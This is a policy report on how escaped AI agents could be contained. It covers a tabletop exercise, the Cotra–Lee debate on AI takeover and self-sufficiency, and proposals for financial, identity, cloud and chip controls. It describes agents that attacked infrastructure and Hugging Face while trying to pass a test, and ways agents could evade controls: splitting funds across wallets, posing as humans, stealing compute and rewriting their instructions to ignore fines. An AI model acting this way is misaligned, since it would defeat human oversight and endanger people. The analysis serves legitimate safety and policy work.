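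In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

The players' choices depended heavily on whom they suspected:

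- If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before it spread further.

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess could rule out the response that was needed. Some measures, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised, made sense in every case. But players did not know which systems were most at risk or how to shut them down selectively, and they thought the government's ability to do so was poor. They wanted a back channel to China set up in advance, and one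 group worried that the agents would have compromised ordinary communications.

The exercise doesn't show which response would work, and the researchers made attribution important by hiding the attacker's identity in the first half. But the July 2026 attack suggests that this uncertainty was realistic, since OpenAI took 12 days to connect its own agents to the attack. In the exercise, the players learned who the attacker was after a week.

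### How long will AI need human labour?

An agent that survived all these measures would still need people to repair its machines, run power stations and make chips. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist sceptical of an AI takeover, disagree about how long this dependence will last.

Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would include the robots, mines, factories and power stations the AI systems needed. In January 2026 she wrote that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

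In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee gives a less than 10% chance that AI will stop needing humans within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

**Robots.** Lee thinks today's humanoid robots have inadequate bodies, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra suspects that inadequate AI limits robots more than inadequate bodies do. If she is right, better AI could enable the robots that companies already build to do useful work.

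Even then, AI systems would need a lot of them. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra thinks in terms of millions of bodies. If companies made 10,000 suitable robots in the first year and none wore out, the time needed would depend on how fast production grew:

| Robots needed | Production doubles every year | Production triples every year |
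|---|---|---|
| 10 million | About 10 years | About 7 years |
| 100 million | About 13 years | About 9 years |
| 1 billion | About 17 years | About 11 years |

Much of their disagreement could therefore come from assuming different numbers of robots. But Lee doesn't accept that the robots now in production are good enough to count, so in his view this growth has not yet begun.

**Repair.** Lee argues that a robot would be of little use if it broke down after a week, whereas a human body can work for decades. A million such robots would need 52 million repairs a year. He points to Starship, whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere, perhaps partly because of the labour needed to maintain them. He expects companies to keep using specialised machines for 95% to 99% of a job and to hire people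 for the rest.

Cotra replies that self-sufficiency might not require humanoid robots, because very intelligent AI systems could direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee agrees that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it might take decades.

**Tacit knowledge.** Some skills are hard to learn from a manual. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production. His reason is that thousands of workers know things like which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, since automating the work is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by reading and experimenting.

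Cotra expects strong pressure to automate chip factories because AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can supply. Lee agrees that building more factories would be profitable but questions whether replacing their workers would help much. He guesses that machines already do most of the routine work and that people are there to fix problems. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked about suppliers earlier in the chain, such as mines, where there may be less incentive to automate. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots could do many kinds of work.

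Neither forecast is based on a measurement of how many people AI needs. Cotra guesses that it needs tens of millions today, and she wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time. Lee's examples are good evidence that new robots spread slowly, but Cotra expects far more capable AI to design and operate future ones. Both would change their forecasts if robots improved much faster or slower than they expect.

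### When people work under AI direction

AI systems could run a society long before they could do without people. Cotra and Lee discuss a less demanding milestone than full self-sufficiency, in which people wearing cameras and earpieces do physical work while AI tells them exactly what to do, so they need no expertise. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before AI is fully self-sufficient, although he hopes people would refuse to take part.

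Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers an AI would need. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did everything else. Lee thinks it would take far more, possibly tens of millions, because small jobs that robots can't do are scattered around the world. For example, if AI needed a mineral from Chile, someone would have to be at the mine there.

A workforce of tens of millions would be harder for AI to control than a small one, because many people would have to cooperate. Cotra warns that once AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of volunteers or people acting under threat could be enough.

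### Why needing people is not an off switch

AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would eventually shut down. A system that aims to keep running therefore has a strong reason to keep people alive, but not to obey them. Cotra considers it plausible that AI could take over the world and stay in control while still relying on people for physical work. Dictators also depend on other people's labour, but that dependence doesn't allow any one worker to remove them.

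The deterrent also works only on a system that plans ahead and acts to preserve itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, so the prospect of a distant future without technicians would not have deterred them.

The need for human labour to run infrastructure doesn't give people a practical way to stop a particular agent. Power station workers can't refuse to generate electricity for one program without cutting off everyone else.

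If an escaped agent were running on a rented server, a single technician at the hosting company could unplug the server, but someone would first have to tell the technician which one it was.

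## Keeping agents dependent on accountable intermediaries by design

A technician can unplug the right server only if the host knows which customer is the agent and someone has the authority to order a shutdown. Some researchers want governments and companies to arrange this in advance by requiring agents to get money, computing power and online access through accountable intermediaries. These are legally identifiable suppliers, such as banks and cloud companies, that are held responsible for what they allow.

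On this view, agents' dependence on people is a policy choice. New payment protocols, open-weight models and markets for rented processors are already weakening it, and it will last only if people decide to maintain it.

### Financial access as an off switch

Peter Denton argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) that withdrawing an agent's access to banks and card networks could serve as a "de facto 'kill switch'". Denton works in the Bank of England's payments operations and was writing on Bank Underground, its staff blog, but his proposal doesn't necessarily reflect the Bank's view.

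Controlling advanced chips is a useful way to control AI because few companies make them and authorities can detect them, count them and restrict who gets them. Denton thinks payments share these features. A few large firms handle most payments, and they can see and block transactions. Banks already do this under money-laundering and sanctions laws.

He suggests a two-tier financial system. People would keep their present freedom over their own money, while wallets controlled by agents could face extra rules:

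- Owners would have to register the wallets.
- Regulators could cap the number or value of payments, or restrict what the money is for.
- Payment companies would flag unusual activity and refer it to someone with the power to act.
- Authorities would have powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

Denton leaves open who would enforce this. A central bank might handle threats to financial stability and a consumer regulator might keep the register, or a new authority might do both. He sees it as an advantage that governments could relax the rules if fears about agents proved overstated.

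A spending cap would work only alongside a reliable register, because an agent could otherwise get around it by using several wallets. If regulators limited each agent's wallet to $500 a month, an agent with one wallet could not afford an H100 at the March 2026 price of $1,700, but an agent with 28 wallets could afford eight. The cap could also stop a lawful agent from booking its owner's flights.

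Denton accepts that agents could use cryptocurrency to avoid banks, but argues that most hiring and purchasing still goes through regulated finance, that agents would need exchanges to convert their money, and that decentralised networks tend to develop central hubs. This argument is weaker where hosts and model providers accept cryptocurrency directly, although stablecoin issuers can still freeze the coins they issue.

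He also claims that AI systems cannot act at a meaningful scale without financial access. This is plausible for an agent that needs thousands of processors, but less convincing for one that steals resources. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, spent no money of their own.

### Linking agents to responsible people

Suppliers can apply special rules to agents only if they can recognise them. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose shared systems outside the agents that would attribute actions to agents and people, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and reverse harm. They compare these systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, and training a model to behave well to training drivers.

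A service would attribute an agent's actions by verifying the identity of a person or company and linking that identity to the agent, much as a registry links a car to its driver. The link could stay private. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it for legal action, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Other parties might learn only that a real person was responsible.

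Each running copy of an agent could also have its own ID. If an agent divided a harmful task among several sub-agents, their IDs could link them back to that agent. Investigators could also start from these IDs when looking for every copy of an escaped agent.

A website could give agents a separate entrance, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. If malicious text began spreading from agent to agent, the site could close that channel while people kept using the normal entrance. An "oversight layer" would detect when an agent needed outside intervention and let a person or a trusted program reject its next action.

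After something went wrong, people would report it and use "rollbacks" to void or undo what the agent had done. A company could reverse a mistaken change to its pay records this way. A rollback would help less with stolen secrets, because the thief would still know them.

Much of this depends on agents' cooperation. Chan and colleagues suggest that websites could attract agents to separate channels by offering faster access and higher usage limits. They warn that this opportunity may not last, because agents may soon become good at using websites designed for people. An agent that wanted to hide what it was doing could pose as a person and accept the slower service, and Chan and colleagues consider CAPTCHAs an unreliable way to detect software.

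They also acknowledge risks to lawful users. Criminals could steal IDs or use leaked records to choose valuable targets, and less anonymity could expose people to harassment or deter whistleblowers. They therefore don't think every use of an agent should require a link to someone's identity.

Certificates that vouch for an agent could mislead people too. Chan and colleagues describe TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checking. One study found that sites certified by TrustARC were less trustworthy than uncertified sites.

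The law requires much less than Chan and colleagues propose. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Chan and colleagues suggest that IDs could help companies meet this obligation. But the article does not require a unique ID or the owner's name, so someone could know that a caller was an AI agent without knowing whom to sue.

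### Identity checks for cloud customers

Know-your-customer checks by computing providers would control access to rented processors. By December 2026, the United States had adopted some rules of this kind, though their purpose was to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office, says that the 2018 export-control law does not explicitly cover remote access. Cloud companies have assumed for nearly twenty years that providing computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

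The first of these rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), set new conditions for exporting certain chips to China and Macau. The Federal Register text requires the final recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

In November 2026 the bureau released a broader interim rule. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres and their American suppliers must therefore check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

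The rule's threshold is 12 million units of Total Processing Performance, a measure of computing power used in export law. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, and an agent running on eight would use around 1% of it. Neither rule would require a cloud company to identify an American customer who rented eight H100s for an agent.

The Remote Access Security Act would grant wider powers. The House passed it in January 2026, but it was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Supporters such as the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) want cloud companies to be required to check their customers. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

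The Cloud Security Act, a more modest proposal introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). As in the earlier hypothetical example, such reports could do more to stop an agent than refusals alone.

But reports are useful only if investigators can follow them up. Suppose a million customers rent processors, ten of them are escaped agents, and a check catches all ten but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Investigators would receive about 10,000 false alarms and ten real ones. If companies suspended every flagged account pending investigation, nearly all the customers harmed would be lawful ones.

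### Tracking advanced chips

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for licences that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Inspectors would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there. They would also verify that owners had destroyed the chips they declared obsolete.

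The chips themselves could help enforce the rules through updates to their firmware, the software closest to the hardware. A chip could report its location, connect only to approved chips, or stop working unless a trusted authority regularly renewed its permission to run. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect these measures to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and to improve as owners replace old hardware, though they don't claim the measures would be perfectly secure.

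Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a check in which a server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the signal, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away (10 × 200 ÷ 2). A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not speed up the signal to make it seem closer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that using several servers would locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres.

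That is enough to show which country a chip is probably in, but not who is using it. An escaped agent that rented a properly licensed chip would pass the check. Tracking would mainly help the authorities identify which companies owned hardware that could be running a large agent.

The Chip Security Act would require some tracking of advanced chips that leave the United States. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted on-site audits or company certifications instead of signal-based location checks. Nvidia had already announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own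 tracking software.

The bill would let Congress learn where exported chips are, but would not give it the power to turn them off. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by supporters at CAIS Action Fund, quotes a clause that bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside an approved area.

Some opponents think even location checks are too risky. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the checks could create weaknesses that compromise the systems the chips run. A system that had to renew every chip's permission to run would be a more serious single point of failure. An outage could stop lawful computing around the world, and someone who stole the authority's signing key could keep smuggled chips running.

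Controls might also drive customers to other suppliers. A former congressman writes in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that he voted in 1998 to regulate commercial satellites as munitions, and that foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. It is unclear from these figures how much of the growth was due to export controls, and the tracking requirement was not yet law. But the satellite example is a good reason to doubt that one country could maintain a chokepoint indefinitely.

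Smugglers already get around the existing controls. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. A researcher told Transformer that shipments ranged from a handful of processors to 10,000. Even the smallest of these shipments may be enough for an agent.

### Agents with no traceable owner

All these checks work best when there is a person or company to hold responsible. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (2026) considers what to do when there isn't. An agent could become "untethered" if its owner deliberately set it free, died, or hid behind a shell company. Pearson presents the paper's proposal as an exploratory test, not a recommendation.

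Under this scheme, an untethered agent would register, receive a cryptographic credential and post money that a court could seize. Suppliers would sell computing power only to agents that presented the credential. Pearson, borrowing from the researcher Shruti Rajagopalan, compares an unregistered agent to a ship without a nationality, which the authorities may presume to be unlawful. Governments might also make anyone who dealt with an unregistered agent liable for what it did.

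The posted money is meant to compensate victims and give the agent something to lose. But an agent can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an agent's only asset is the $10,000 it has posted, and a shortcut would cause $1 million of harm. If the authorities had a 50% chance of catching it, its expected loss would be $5,000, compared with $500,000 if it could pay in full. A shortcut worth $6,000 to the agent would still be profitable. Compulsory insurance could cover larger losses, but an insurer would have trouble setting a price if the agent could abandon its identity after a claim.

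According to Pearson, a deeper problem is that the registered identity may not be what makes the decisions. An agent can change models, copy itself or share its credential. Seizing the money in one account might not affect the copy that caused the harm. The threat of a fine would also fail if money did not affect the agent's decisions, or if the agent rewrote its own instructions to ignore fines.

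The entry requirement is also paradoxical. An agent with no owner would need money before it could register, so unless someone lent it the money, it would already have been earning outside the system. Pearson expects most agents to register anyway, because unregistered wealth would be hard to spend, but concludes that the scheme would mainly cover agents that were already inclined to obey the law.

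The scheme would also require a change in agents' legal status because, according to Pearson, they cannot legally hold assets today. The European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personhood" for robots in 2017, but the European Commission shelved it. Several US states have introduced bills to bar AI from legal personhood, while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed in 2026 that AI agents be able to own and manage companies. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that US company law already permits something similar if all of a company's human members withdraw and leave software in charge, but others dispute this.

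Letting agents own assets could undermine the dependence Denton wants to preserve. An agent that legally owned a bank account would need no human sponsor, and its former operator would have no right to empty it. Control would then rest with courts and the companies that sell computing power.

### Open-weight models on private hardware

The proposals differ most in what they could do about an open-weight model on a privately owned computer.

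| Proposal | Input it controls | Who would enforce it | Effect on an open-weight model on private hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered wallets and spending caps | Money | Financial regulators and payment companies | It keeps running, but can buy less |
| Agent IDs and separate channels | Accounts and online services | Websites, with courts able to demand names | It keeps running, but some websites may refuse it |
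| Customer checks | Rented processors | Cloud companies, under government rules | None unless it tries to rent more |
| Chip licences and tracking | Advanced processors | Export authorities and chip makers | Officials may learn where a data-centre chip is; a gaming card escapes notice |
| Registration with posted money | Rented processors and the agent's assets | Registrars, computing companies and courts | None unless it needs a registered supplier |

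A volunteer could run a small model on a gaming graphics card and pay for it from an ordinary bank account, so the agent would need no wallet, cloud company or licensed chip. Pearson admits that checks on computing providers would miss agents running open models on their own hardware.

Such an agent would still have to rent processors to grow much larger, and it might need accounts to earn money or deal with people. These proposals could therefore keep it small even if they could not stop it.

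Of the measures above, only a requirement to renew each chip's permission to operate could remotely stop a model on someone's own machine. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose this requirement for high-end chips. To stop the volunteer's agent, governments would have to extend it to gaming cards, and therefore to home computers.

### Power over who may compute and pay

Opponents fear that prospect. The strongest case against these proposals is an essay from Blockchain Commons, which promotes digital systems that users control themselves. The essay's author, who helped write an early version of the web encryption standard TLS, takes the suspension of Fable 5 as proof that a government can switch off a leading AI model for everyone overnight.

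Blockchain Commons argues that if people need someone's approval to use a capability, they have a permission rather than a right. It expects that people who want to use a leading model will next have to pass identity checks and have their use monitored. It has seen this pattern before, in systems such as platforms and digital identity schemes that were supposed to give people autonomy but became ways for a few organisations to control them.

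On this account, people need to be able to leave, and should own the model, the hardware and the cryptographic keys so that nobody can cut them off. Better rules would not solve the problem, because whoever grants permission could still withdraw it. The argument does not depend on today's officials having bad motives, since a later government would inherit the same powers.

Supporters of controls have several replies. Chan and colleagues would keep names confidential until someone had a legal reason to see them. Denton would leave people's own finances alone and restrict only agents. Thresholds like the one in the November rule exempt almost everyone who rents a few processors. Governments could also let people challenge a shutdown in court, as the British proposal for data centres would.

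Denton's reply is the hardest to defend. Pearson points out that agents and people can act for each other, so a law that treats them differently is difficult to enforce. An agent that was refused a wallet could pay a person to open one. To prevent this, banks would have to monitor ordinary customers for signs that they were acting for agents, which would extend the restrictions to people.

Concentrating control can also make an uncontrolled agent more dangerous, because an office that could disable chips or freeze wallets around the world would be a valuable target for it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through flaws in a single package server that many of them shared. Dividing these powers among several bodies would reduce this risk but would also slow an emergency shutdown.

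Private ownership can also leave agents under human control. If millions of people ran their own agents, no government or company could stop all the agents, but each owner could stop their own if they noticed a problem and were willing to act.

Blockchain Commons does not explain how to give people irrevocable control of models, hardware and keys while denying it to agents. These three things are also most of what an agent would need to keep running without its operator. Sellers could check that buyers are people, but that would bring back the identity checks that Blockchain Commons opposes, and a buyer could still hand everything over to an agent.
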